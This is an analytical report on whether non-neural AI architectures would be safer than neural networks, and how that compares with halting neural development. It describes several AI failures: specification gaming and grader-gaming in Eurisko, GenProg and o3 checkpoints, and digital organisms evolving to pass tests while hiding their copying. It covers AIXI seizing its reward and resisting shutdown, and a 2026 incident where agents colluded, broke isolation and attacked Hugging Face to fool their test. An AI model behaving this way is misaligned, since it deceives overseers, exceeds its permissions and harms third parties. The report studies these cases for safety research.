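# Non-neural AI as a safety hedge: how it compares with neural networks and with halting their development

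## Neural networks, their alternatives and the decision to be made

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that an automatic training procedure adjusts. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are all built around neural networks. Their developers can measure what these systems do, but nobody fully understands how the weights produce that behaviour, which worries people who expect AI to become much more powerful. They mainly fear misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. A related but more everyday problem is specification gaming (also called reward hacking), in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way the objective's author did not want.

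One response is to invest in non-neural architectures, designs whose main reasoning happens in something other than a large trained network, such as rules, search, probability models or ordinary code. Supporters hope these systems will be more interpretable, meaning that people can better tell what their internal parts represent and why they act as they do. The investment would be a hedge in case neural AI, the main approach, proves unsafe. Sceptics answer that the alternatives would be no safer or would come too late, or that halting neural development matters more.

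### How training produces a network

The smallest possible network has one input *x*, one weight *w* and the output *w* × *x*. Suppose it is trained on a single example, in which an input of 2 should give an output of 6, and its weight starts at 1. The output is then 2, which is 4 too low. A loss function turns that mistake into one number for training to reduce. A common choice is the squared error, here (2 − 6)² = 16.

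Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to the weight, known as the gradient: 2 × (*wx* − 6) × *x*, or −16 at the start. A negative slope means that raising the weight lowers the loss. Gradient descent therefore moves the weight a small step against the slope and repeats. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 1.6, and the next rounds go like this:

| Round | Weight | Output | Loss | Gradient |
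|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.64 | −3.2 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 5.84 | 0.026 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 2.984 | 5.968 | 0.001 | −0.128 |

The weight approaches 3, though no programmer set it to that value. The same procedure, applied to billions of weights or more, produces a large language model. Its examples are passages of text, and for most of the training the loss measures how badly the model predicted the next word.

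The training data determine the weight in a one-weight network, but they may not determine the weights in a network with two. If both inputs equal 1 in every training example and the target output is 6, any two weights that add up to 6 fit the data. A training run that starts from weights of 0 and 0 ends at 3 and 3, while one that starts from 5 and −3 ends at 7 and −1. Both networks have zero loss. But if the second input changes to 0, which never happened in training, the first network outputs 3 and the second outputs 7. The loss depends only on results for the training examples, so it cannot distinguish two mechanisms that give the same outputs on those examples and different outputs elsewhere. A network with billions of weights leaves far more room for such differences than a network with two.

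Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, call such systems "grown, not crafted". The phrase is a chapter title in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The chapter's online companion, *Grown, Not Crafted*, distinguishes AIs from traditional handmade software, even though both are code running on computers. *Why does gradient descent matter?* explains that engineers do write readable code, but this code adjusts the numbers that make up the AI. An expert can know a great deal about this process but very little about the AI it produces. Yudkowsky and Soares's description of the process as trial and error is slightly unfair, since the gradient supplies a direction for every step, but no engineer chose the mechanism that results.

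People who build these systems describe them in much the same way. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei credits the phrase "grown more than they are built" to Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic. Amodei compares developers to gardeners who pick the species and put up the trellis (the network's basic layout, the type of data, the training algorithm), but can't predict the plant's exact shape and find it hard to explain afterwards. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) uses a tomato plant for the same comparison. Amodei wants to keep building such systems, while Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop, so their agreement on this point carries some weight.

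### The alternatives

Symbolic AI manipulates explicit symbols by explicit rules. Its classic product is the expert system, which has a set of if–then rules taken from human specialists and an inference engine that chains them together. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the early 1970s to identify the bacteria behind severe infections, had about 600 rules. One rule from a teaching version is roughly that if the sample came from the blood, the organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped, and the patient has serious burns, then there is weak evidence (0.4, where 1 means certainty) that the organism is *Pseudomonas*. A doctor can read that rule and dispute it. But expert systems are laborious to build because somebody has to draw every rule out of an expert, a problem known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

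Search and planning programs decide what to do by examining possible futures. They need a world model, which represents how the environment works and predicts what will happen. In chess the world model is the rules of the game, which a programmer can write down completely. The program tries its own moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth, then scores the positions it reaches and works backwards to find the best first move. A shortcut called alpha-beta search avoids most of this work. If move A guarantees a score of 3, and the opponent has a reply to move B that holds the score to 1, the program can drop move B without examining the other replies. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, worked this way. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* that its engineers could have explained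 the full meaning of every number inside it and predicted with some confidence what changing a number would do. Planning programs did so well at games in large part because programmers could copy the world model from the rules, which they can't do in most other areas of life.

A probabilistic program is code that describes the process leading from hidden values to observed data (*Applications of Probabilistic Programming*, 2016), so that the computer can infer the hidden values from observations. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018) uses the bias of a coin as an example. A two-line program can draw an unknown bias between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, then flip a coin with that bias ten times. If eight flips come up heads, the inference engine computes a distribution of plausible biases with an average of (8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.75. The average is below the observed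 0.8 because of the starting assumption that all biases are equally likely. Anyone who disagrees with that assumption can change the line of code that sets it.

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification or fits examples. *Program Synthesis using Conflict-Driven Learning* (Feng, Martins and colleagues, 2017) describes a common method, which goes through the programs expressible in a small special-purpose language in order of some score and returns the first one that satisfies the user's specification. Spreadsheet tools use such methods to reformat text from a few samples. According to the *Report of the Workshop on Program Synthesis for Scientific Computing* (2021), early systems started from mathematically precise specifications, but these are hard to get right, so much of the field moved to examples and later brought in neural networks too. A program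 can fit the examples without doing what the user wants. If the only sample turns "Ada Lovelace" into "A. Lovelace", a program that always prints "A. Lovelace" fits perfectly. The two-weight network had the same problem, but anyone reading this program would spot it at once.

Plain code is software that people write directly. Amodei gives the examples of a video game character that says a line and a delivery app that accepts a tip, each because a human programmed it to do exactly that. Errors in such code are therefore easier to trace than errors in a neural network. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a 2024 demonstration at the research lab Transluce, in which a small language model answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The researchers found that some of the strongest activity inside the network was associated with the September 11 attacks, and with dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come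 after 9.9. When they suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the work but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program. Code with an exact meaning also suits formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a stated property.

### From rules to weights

Few working systems today are purely neural or purely non-neural. A system that combines the two is a hybrid, usually called "neurosymbolic" if the non-neural part is symbolic. We can roughly place a system between the two extremes by asking what would be left without its neural networks.

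Halting neural network development would not affect the medical program MYCIN, because it never used a neural network. When asked, it could list the questions and rules behind a diagnosis, and it reasoned only with those rules.

The chess engine Stockfish sits further along. Until 2020 it scored positions with a formula that experts had assembled from chess concepts. That August, Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced a small neural network for the same job, trained on the engine's own evaluations of millions of positions. The search stayed the same. In 60,000 fast test games, the version with the network scored 63 per cent against the version with the formula. Users could choose between them until Stockfish 16.1 removed the formula. Developers still write the search by hand, and on the best hardware Stockfish 18 examines more than 500 million positions a second. The current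 release, Stockfish 19, has a network trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a different neural engine. Without its network, Stockfish would still look ahead through legal moves, but it would have no way to evaluate the positions it reached. Over these six years the project moved steadily toward the neural end because the learned part played better.

*EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public service that completes proofs in Lean, a language for mathematics and programs in which a small trusted core, the kernel, checks every step. A language model proposes a proof, reads Lean's error messages and revises. Before the service returns anything, a separate program confirms that the user's statement is unchanged and replays the proof in the kernel. The service proved 670 of the 672 university competition problems in PutnamBench. The model's generation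 took 86 per cent of the running time and Lean's checking 9 per cent. A user can therefore trust the finished proof without trusting the model, but the neural network does almost all the work of finding the proof, and without it Lean would have nothing to check.

A pure language model, which answers from its weights with no outside tool, is at the fully neural end of the range. Its input is a string of numbers that represent words, and it produces its answer entirely by arithmetic on those numbers. Brain emulation, which would copy a brain's wiring into software, and other brain-like designs are also neural in the broad sense, so this report does not count them as alternatives.

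By the definition above, MYCIN is non-neural, EUREKA is a hybrid that relies heavily on its network, and Stockfish's classification is debatable. A funder who offers money for "non-neural AI" has to decide which of these systems qualify. People also want an alternative that somebody can read and that somebody designed, but a system can have one property without the other. For example, people can often read a synthesised program even though nobody designed it line by line.

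### The options

The decision is between three courses, which a large enough budget could partly combine.

The hedge is to fund alternatives to neural networks. The forum post *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?* advocates this in the hope that systems assembled from understandable functions would be safer. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it, has a related aim but would still use trained networks. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) suggests that outside money might best go to research that differs from the companies' own, and that work on intrinsically safe systems ("safety by design") may progress slowly without it. One commenter on the forum post replied that nobody knows of a neurosymbolic design meaningfully safer than deep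 learning, but still called the lack of alignment research on such systems a big mistake.

A halt is an enforced stop to the development of more capable neural systems, while slowing means limits that only delay it. Yudkowsky and Soares are the best-known advocates of a halt, and AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes their demand as unprecedented collective action. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that superhuman AI would be a death sentence if people build it with "anything remotely like modern methods" and anything like today's understanding. That leaves room in principle for some other method, and a halt could give people time to find one. But the same objection would apply to an alternative that its builders understood no better than a neural network.

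The remaining option is to make neural systems safer. Amodei argues for this because he thinks progress is too powerful to stop and people can only steer it. He runs a company that sells such systems, so he has a stake in that claim, but that does not make it false. The work includes making better use of human feedback in training, developing tools for reading a network's internals, making networks reliable on unusual inputs and testing for dangerous abilities. Delaney and colleagues found that most of the leading companies' published safety research was in these areas. If Amodei is right that progress can't be stopped, effort spent on a halt is largely wasted, but if Soares is right, making neural systems safer will not be enough.

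A decision-maker can take the questions in this order, since a firm "no" to an early one weakens the case for the hedge before the later ones come up:

1. Which dangers come from neural networks as such, and which would any sufficiently capable AI bring with it?
2. Are the alternatives in fact easier to understand once they are large enough to be useful?
3. Can they do the work that neural networks now do, either alone or with neural networks writing the readable code and proofs standing in for trust?
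4. If one of them succeeded, could it make matters worse, for instance by giving everyone a faster route to powerful AI?
5. What would a halt or a slowdown require, and does it have to come first for an alternative to arrive in time?
6. Given those answers, how much should go to each course, and what evidence would justify moving the money?

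## Which dangers a different architecture would remove

Replacing neural networks would remove a danger only if the networks caused it. One way to check is to imagine two other systems in the network's place. The first is a perfect search program that has learned nothing. People wrote its objective and world model by hand, and it always finds the action with the highest score. If the danger remains with this program, it comes from optimisation, and any sufficiently capable optimiser will have it. The second system learns from data but stores what it learns as rules, ordinary programs or tables of probabilities. If the danger is absent from the search program but present in this system, it comes from learning. If neither system has the danger, it is specific to gradient-trained networks.

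Some dangers come from optimisation. If a company tells an AI to reduce the number of complaints on record, even a perfect search program would find that closing the complaints line brings the number to zero. Other dangers come from learning, as when a vision system sorts fruit well until the lighting changes. Rules learned from photographs taken under a single lamp could also fail this way, but a program with a correct handwritten model of fruit would not.

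| Danger | Where it can arise | What a non-neural design would change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective: developers ask for something they do not really want | Any capable optimiser | Little, though people can read and correct a written objective |
| Specification gaming | Any capable optimiser | Little, though the trick may be easier to spot |
| Instrumental goals, such as resisting shutdown | Any capable optimiser whose world model includes the people who could stop it | Nothing, unless the new design has a narrower world model |
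| Misuse by people with bad aims | Any capable system | Nothing |
| Goals that generalise badly | Anything that learns its goal from data | Removes the danger if people can write the goal by hand |
| Adversarial inputs, chosen to make a system fail | Mostly systems that learn from data | Changes which attacks work; handwritten code has bugs to exploit |
| Hidden goals | Anything that learns, but networks make them hard to find | May make them easier to find |

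No danger in the table is unique to neural networks. Hidden goals come closest, because nobody can yet read a network well enough to rule them out. But the table covers only whether a danger can arise without a network. A non-neural system could still have fewer of these failures, or ones that people notice sooner.

### Optimisation without a network

Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s and early 1980s, was an entirely symbolic AI. It consisted of heuristics (rules of thumb, written as code), some of which could invent and revise others. Each heuristic had a worth score that rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery. Lenat reported that the score of one newly invented heuristic climbed almost to the maximum, and at first he couldn't see why. He then found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable discovery, this heuristic added its own name to the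 list of discoverers.

This is specification gaming in a program without a neural network or gradient descent. Lenat could find the heuristic responsible because it was a rule he could read and watch run. Preventing the behavior was harder, because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small part of the program that they could not modify.

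Evolved programs do similar things. An evolutionary algorithm copies programs, changes the copies at random and keeps those with the highest scores. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of evolution surprising the people who ran it. Several concern GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order, GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which is never out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers in a set of files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to that program and all its competitors. When researchers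 limited the processor time a program could use, GenProg evolved programs that stayed within the limit by sleeping forever.

Other cases in the collection don't involve software repair. One evolved lens system was twice as good as the best known designs, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. A search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms put all the atoms at the same point, because the physicists' energy model didn't rule this out. The collection's famous simulated creatures, which fell over instead of walking, are weaker evidence here because they had small neural networks for brains. The organisers chose the stories from 90 submissions for their interest, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often evolution exploits flaws in the score. Lehman and colleagues think evolution's most common surprise is probably a gap between what people meant to select and what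 they actually selected. In the GenProg cases, the researchers changed the score or banned the behaviour and eventually got working repairs, but that remedy depends on somebody noticing the problem while it is still easy to fix.

These systems were weak, so it is worth asking what happens at the other extreme. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, use a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The most intelligent agent by this definition is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that Hutter devised. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations, and gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. It then chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

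V(*a*) = Σ 2^(−length of *q*) × (total future reward if *q* is the true environment),

where the sum runs over all programs *q* that fit its observations so far, and the reward is what AIXI would collect by taking *a* and then following its best plan. No real computer could finish this calculation. But AIXI has no neural network and no flaws in its reasoning from evidence, so any danger it poses must come from optimisation.

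The main danger is that AIXI would seize control of its reward, which in the formula is a number received through an input. People may send a high number for good work, but AIXI maximises the number whatever produces it. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 a day for 100 days, or 80 in total. Suppose also that trying to take over the source of the signal means ten days without reward, then the maximum of 1 a day for 90 days if the attempt succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the chance of success is *p*, the attempt earns 90*p* on average, which is more than honest work when *p* is above 89 per cent. With 1,000 days ahead, the threshold falls to 800/990, or about 81 per cent. AIXI could raise *p* by concealing its preparations or keeping people away from the equipment, so a reward meant as encouragement can give it a reason to act against people.

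There are two good replies to this argument. The first is that AIXI would have to learn that it could interfere with the signal, and its experience might never suggest this. The second is that the formula treats the agent as separate from the world, connected only by its inputs and outputs, which Everitt and colleagues point out is unrealistic for a machine that is part of the world it acts on. AIXI is therefore a poor guide to how a real machine would treat threats to its own hardware. The second reply does less to weaken the argument about reward, because the button, the wire and the person pressing the button are all part of the environment that AIXI models. A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the world instead of the signal, but that changes the objective, and people could try it with a neural network too.

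The argument for instrumental goals is broader because it applies even to machines without a reward signal. An instrumental goal is one that helps achieve another goal. Everitt and colleagues list self-improvement, acquiring resources, and preserving oneself and one's goals, all of which help with nearly any end goal. For example, a machine whose end goal is to compute digits of π will compute more of them if nobody switches it off. There are exceptions, since an agent might gain by changing its goals so that it always honours contracts, if this made others more willing to deal with it. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so greater intelligence would not correct a foolish end goal.

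Stockfish plans extremely well but has never resisted being switched off, because its world model contains only a chessboard and no plan it evaluates could involve the off switch. A fully neural engine that evaluated only chess moves would be just as harmless in this respect. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued for keeping AI systems specialised in roughly this way, without any agent that makes long-term plans. Bostrom and the essayist Gwern doubt that people would stick to this, since a tool becomes more useful with every task they hand over to it. A funder persuaded by Drexler should pay for narrow systems, and whether they are neural matters much less.

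### Learning without a network

Writing the goal by hand removes some dangers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recalls an agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead, because the coin had always been at the right-hand end in training. The agent was a neural network, but a symbolic learner that prefers short rules could make the same mistake, since "move right" fits the training levels as well as "move towards the coin" does. As with the program that always printed "A. Lovelace", a person could read the rule and spot the error. Better still, a programmer could write "reach the coin" and skip the learning, because reaching a coin is easy to define. For a goal like keeping a patient healthy, a handwritten definition would probably leave something out, so the system would have a wrong objective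 instead of a learned goal that generalises badly.

Hidden behaviour can also evolve in ordinary code. The biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and compete for room. To stop them from evolving to copy faster, he paused the system after every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then rose. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared, so they passed the test but still copied quickly outside it.

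He then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Some organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, at random. One that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could still copy faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each family line in the normal environment and removing any organism that copied faster than its ancestors. Nobody would say that these programs had intentions, and Ofria could work out what they were doing. But the test had selected for concealment, and it would exert the same pressure on any learner that could vary its behaviour.

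The usual examples of adversarial inputs are images with tiny changes that make a neural network misclassify them. Other learning systems are vulnerable too. Spammers have long added innocent words to get past filters based on word probabilities. Handwritten programs can also fail, as in an anecdote Lehman and colleagues report from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin. Students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. Most of the programs used conventional search, but one was an evolved neural network that learned to open with a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their internal boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed. The students could read the code that failed and could have fixed it with one line limiting the board's size, whereas a neural network's weaknesses rarely have such a simple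 fix.

### Reward-seeking in current networks

In 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published good evidence of how reward affects the most advanced neural systems. They studied reward-seeking, which they define as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A grader is the automatic process that scores a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, which then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that aims to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend.

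The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted opposite things. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while the leadership wanted honesty, and in the other copy's documents these preferences were reversed. Using documents instead of simply telling the model about the preferences made it less likely to recognise a test. If the documents had described only the grader, a well-meaning model might have assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing.

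The models came from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Each had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking the promise. The team made about 300 attempts for each figure:

| Stage of training | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
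|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Early in training, changing the belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise, from 0.32 to 0.67. Late in training, it multiplied them by about 68. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports and in a test of trivial coding habits, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The team ran the coding test at four stages of training and averaged the results over 14 sets of tasks. The grader gained influence relative to users, leadership and a fictional EU law, while conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less, so it is unlikely that the later models were simply more easily swayed by documents.

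The network's architecture was the same throughout, so it can't by itself explain the change between stages. Reward training is the obvious candidate. Højmark and colleagues looked for other explanations, such as better recall of the documents, but found none that accounted for the results. They caution that this was one run in one family of models. The experiment also included no non-neural learner, so it can't rule out that the network contributed.

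There is reason to expect something similar in other learners. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a toy mathematical model, proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose there are ten training tasks, each with its own local trick, and one general strategy, working out what the grader rewards, succeeds on all of them. Suppose also that each success doubles the weight of whatever produced it. After one round of all ten tasks, each local trick has doubled once, while the general strategy has doubled ten times and is 1,024 times as strong as it was. Even if it started out 100 times weaker than each local trick, it is now about five times stronger. This arithmetic doesn't require a neural network. Eurisko's freeloading heuristic was also a general strategy, since it could benefit from any discovery.

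Another result suggests that neural networks may make bad habits spread from one task to another. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks in which they could get full marks by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues found that after this training, the average shift in coding style towards the grader's preference had risen from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Training that rewarded cheating on tests had apparently also affected the models' choices about loops and list formats. One possible explanation is that a network uses many of the same weights for different behaviours, so strengthening one changes others. A system made of separate rules could strengthen "edit the test file" without altering its rule about loops. If this is right, the spread is at least partly due to the use of neural networks, but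 confirming it would take an experiment with both kinds of learner.

The same question arose outside a controlled experiment in the most serious incident of 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, describes OpenAI's test of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test scored them so that they could fool it. METR found that the agents had recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

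OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces much of this to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original and copied it, and the training procedure rewarded the result. This general type of cheating became more common over the training runs that produced the models in the incident. The impossible tasks also mattered. The test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product. The network's weights were the same in that comparison, so much of this tendency depends on the instructions and software around the network.

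The incident is therefore stronger evidence against the reward training and the test than against neural networks. The program that GenProg evolved, which deleted the answer files, also attacked its grader, but with far less skill. The networks supplied the skill, and a non-neural agent too weak to break into another company would have been safer for that reason alone. But anyone planning to use non-neural AI as a hedge has to assume that it will eventually become strong, and the same rewards would then be dangerous again.

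### What developers gave up with symbolic AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that architecture matters more than this. Early AI programs such as Deep Blue had explicit rules that people could inspect, independent components with specific jobs, and mathematical guarantees that they worked correctly. Deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, proved more versatile. Deep Blue could only play chess, while AlphaZero mastered several games by playing against itself. Competition then pushed developers towards whatever performed best, so they traded away what Hendrycks calls "the clarity, separability, and certainty of symbolic AI" and at each step had less control over how their systems worked.

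This history is largely right, and Stockfish's developers likewise replaced their readable scoring formula with a network that played better. But using it to argue that symbolic AI is safer requires more care, because the comparison changes two things at once. Deep Blue was both symbolic and confined to chess, and much of its safety came from that confinement, as the off-switch example shows. AlphaZero was neural and no more likely than Deep Blue to take over the world. Eurisko is a fairer comparison because it was symbolic and free to rewrite itself, and it gamed its own scoring.

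The three qualities also help in different ways. Clarity helps people find a fault after it has appeared. Lenat could identify the freeloading heuristic, and GenProg's users could see what a bad repair did, but clarity prevented neither fault. Its value also depends on whether large symbolic systems stay readable. Certainty offers less than it seems to, because the mathematical guarantee covers the search and not the scoring. Alpha-beta search will pick a move that the program scores as highly as the one a full search to the same depth would pick, but the scoring may be wrong. If it is, a more reliable search will exploit the mistake more reliably.

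Separability is the architectural feature that would most plausibly prevent harm. If planning, world model and objective are distinct components, people can limit what one of them may change, or replace a faulty one without disturbing the rest. But symbolic designs don't automatically have this property. Eurisko's heuristics had access to the whole system, and Lenat had to add the separation himself. Engineers can also put barriers around a neural network, but it is harder to put them between the behaviours inside it. "Non-neural" is therefore too loose a requirement for funding alternatives. A better one would be that no part of the system can alter the part that evaluates it.

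Hendrycks argues that natural selection will shape any population of AI agents that vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates, and that it tends to favour selfish agents. None of these conditions requires neural networks. If companies competed using symbolic agents, those that cut corners profitably would spread too, and their builders would face the same pressure to sacrifice clarity and separation for performance.

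## Testing whether an alternative is easier to understand

Changing the architecture would leave most of these dangers in place, so the case for non-neural AI depends heavily on whether people could spot problems sooner than they can in a neural network. Lenat found Eurisko's freeloading heuristic by reading it, but Eurisko was small and he had written much of it himself. A non-neural system that could replace today's networks would be enormous and would have learned most of its contents from data, so its builders might find it as hard to read as a network.

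### What remains without the labels

Bayesian networks are a common example of readable AI. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each variable. A well-known example, in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has five variables. The season affects whether a sprinkler runs and whether it rains, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. If every variable has two possible values, the model needs only eleven probabilities: one for the season, two each for the sprinkler, the rain and the slipperiness, and four for the wetness, which has two causes.

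The model's conclusions match common sense. Suppose that in the current season the sprinkler and the rain each have a 50 per cent chance, independently of each other, and that either one always wets the pavement. If the pavement is wet, the chance of rain is two-thirds. If we then learn that the sprinkler was on, the chance of rain falls back to a half, because the sprinkler already explains the water.

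In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, John Wentworth (2022) asks what would be left if random strings replaced the variables' names. For example, season might become *xq7*, sprinkler *bf2*, rain *mk9*, wet *zt4* and slippery *hw1*. The computer's answers stay the same, since it never used the names. When *zt4* is true, the chance of *mk9* is two-thirds, and it falls to a half when *bf2* is also true. A reader can still follow the arrows and work out how any change would spread, but nothing in the model shows that it is about the weather. The same mathematics could describe a person whose room temperature and exercise vary with the season, whose sleep depends on both, and whose productivity depends on sleep.

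For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting a system's internal parts to things in the world. A researcher can make such a connection by showing that a neuron reliably becomes active when a picture contains a tree. Typing "tree" beside a variable doesn't establish one, because the variable may track something else. Without the names, finding out what a variable represents is the same problem as finding out what a neuron represents, and Wentworth thinks people are no better at solving it for variables. He even thinks the success of neural networks is somewhat lucky, because nobody is tempted to think they understand an unlabelled neuron.

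Labels on small models often deserve more trust than Wentworth's argument suggests, although he is right about what the computer uses. When an engineer connects a variable to a rain gauge and names it "rain", anyone can check the connection. But if a program learns the variable from data and somebody names it afterwards, the name is a guess. The variable might track humidity instead, and nobody would notice until a day that was foggy but dry. Similarly, according to one reply to the post, handwritten logic is clear because nobody used machine learning to make it, and people could build a readable neural network the same way, by choosing a meaning for each neuron and setting the weights to match.

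The arrows in a Bayesian network can also be informative, even if every intermediate variable has a meaningless name, because people who deploy a system normally know what its inputs and outputs mean. Suppose a bank uses such a network to approve loans, and no path connects the postcode field to the decision, even ignoring the arrows' direction. The bank then knows that changing the postcode can't change the decision, although other fields might still reveal where an applicant lives. It couldn't conclude this from the structure of a typical neural network, because almost every input has a path to every output.

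### How many parts need explaining

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who commented on the post, agreed with its main point but thought the title too strong. He compares a neural network with a probabilistic program that solves the same problem using far fewer unlabelled parameters (adjustable numbers). A program with 5 parameters is obviously easier to understand than a network with 5,000. A program with a trillion parameters is also a thousand times smaller than a network with a quadrillion, but presumably nobody could understand either. Reading through that program at one parameter a second would take about 32,000 years.

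An alternative can therefore be more interpretable than a neural network and still be no use to a safety inspector. But AI assistants can now do much of the reading, so the limit on what people can inspect isn't fixed. A thousand assistants, each a thousand times faster than a person, would get through the trillion parameters in 12 days and the quadrillion in 32 years. The thousandfold difference would then matter again, if people could trust the assistants and understand their reports.

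Probabilistic programming researchers replied that designers can also restrict what a system can learn by choosing its building blocks in advance, as in program synthesis. A system that learns handwritten characters might build each one only from pen strokes. Its program for an unfamiliar character would still be a list of strokes, so a reader knows what every part means before the system learns anything. Byrnes accepts this for handwriting but doubts that it would hold for a model of the whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated. Such a model would have to cover the colour of tyres, the etiquette of wearing white after Labor Day and which inequality to try in a maths problem. He also asks how anyone would automatically put English labels on the intuitions the physicist Edward Witten uses to think about mathematics.

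Another commenter defended Bayesian networks because people know how they reach their conclusions. Programmers write the inference algorithm, which combines the tables in a fixed way. With a neural network, researchers first have to discover what procedure the weights carry out. Finding that it was performing Bayesian inference over some huge Bayesian network would be great progress, even if the variables remained a mystery. Anyone who starts with a Bayesian network already has that knowledge. Wentworth partly accepted this argument, and it is hard to dismiss because it doesn't depend on labels or on small size. But an inspector who knows that a system reasons correctly from its stored probabilities still has to find out what those probabilities are about.

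The essayist Gwern suggested a more pessimistic rule: "Any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful." A commenter replied with three counterexamples: the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software for producing realistic images, and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. These are all useful models, and although each is too large for one person to know completely, its engineers can read any part they need. But people designed and wrote them, and the commenter conceded that using program synthesis to do the same was still in its infancy. Neural networks can now write large programs too, though somebody would have to audit the results.

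A further comment attributes the difference to how developers optimise a system. They can train each piece for a job that people understand, having worked out how the pieces fit together, or they can train everything at once for the final result. The commenter expects the piecemeal approach to scale further before misalignment becomes catastrophic, though it may perform much worse. The pieces could be neural or non-neural, so a funder who cares about readability might look for this approach in both kinds of system.

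### Whether the difficulty comes from the world

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn thinks that much more readable alternatives to neural networks probably don't exist. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) notes that every known general intelligence, including every animal brain, consists of huge numbers of simple connected units. Among such systems that people know how to build, 1a3orn considers ordinary neural networks the easiest to study, because their calculations are synchronized and researchers can copy every weight exactly. In a brain, signals arrive at irregular times and measuring even one connection is hard.

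1a3orn also argues that the difficulty comes from what a system learns about rather than its structure. People can write about anything that exists, might exist or could not exist, so a program that predicts text well needs some representation of all of it. 1a3orn predicts "with high confidence" that any machine learning model that predicts text as well as transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, will also be very hard to interpret at first. Nobody has built a non-neural model that predicts text that well, so the prediction is untested. Even if it is correct, such a model might still be somewhat easier to interpret than a transformer, or become much easier after a few years of study.

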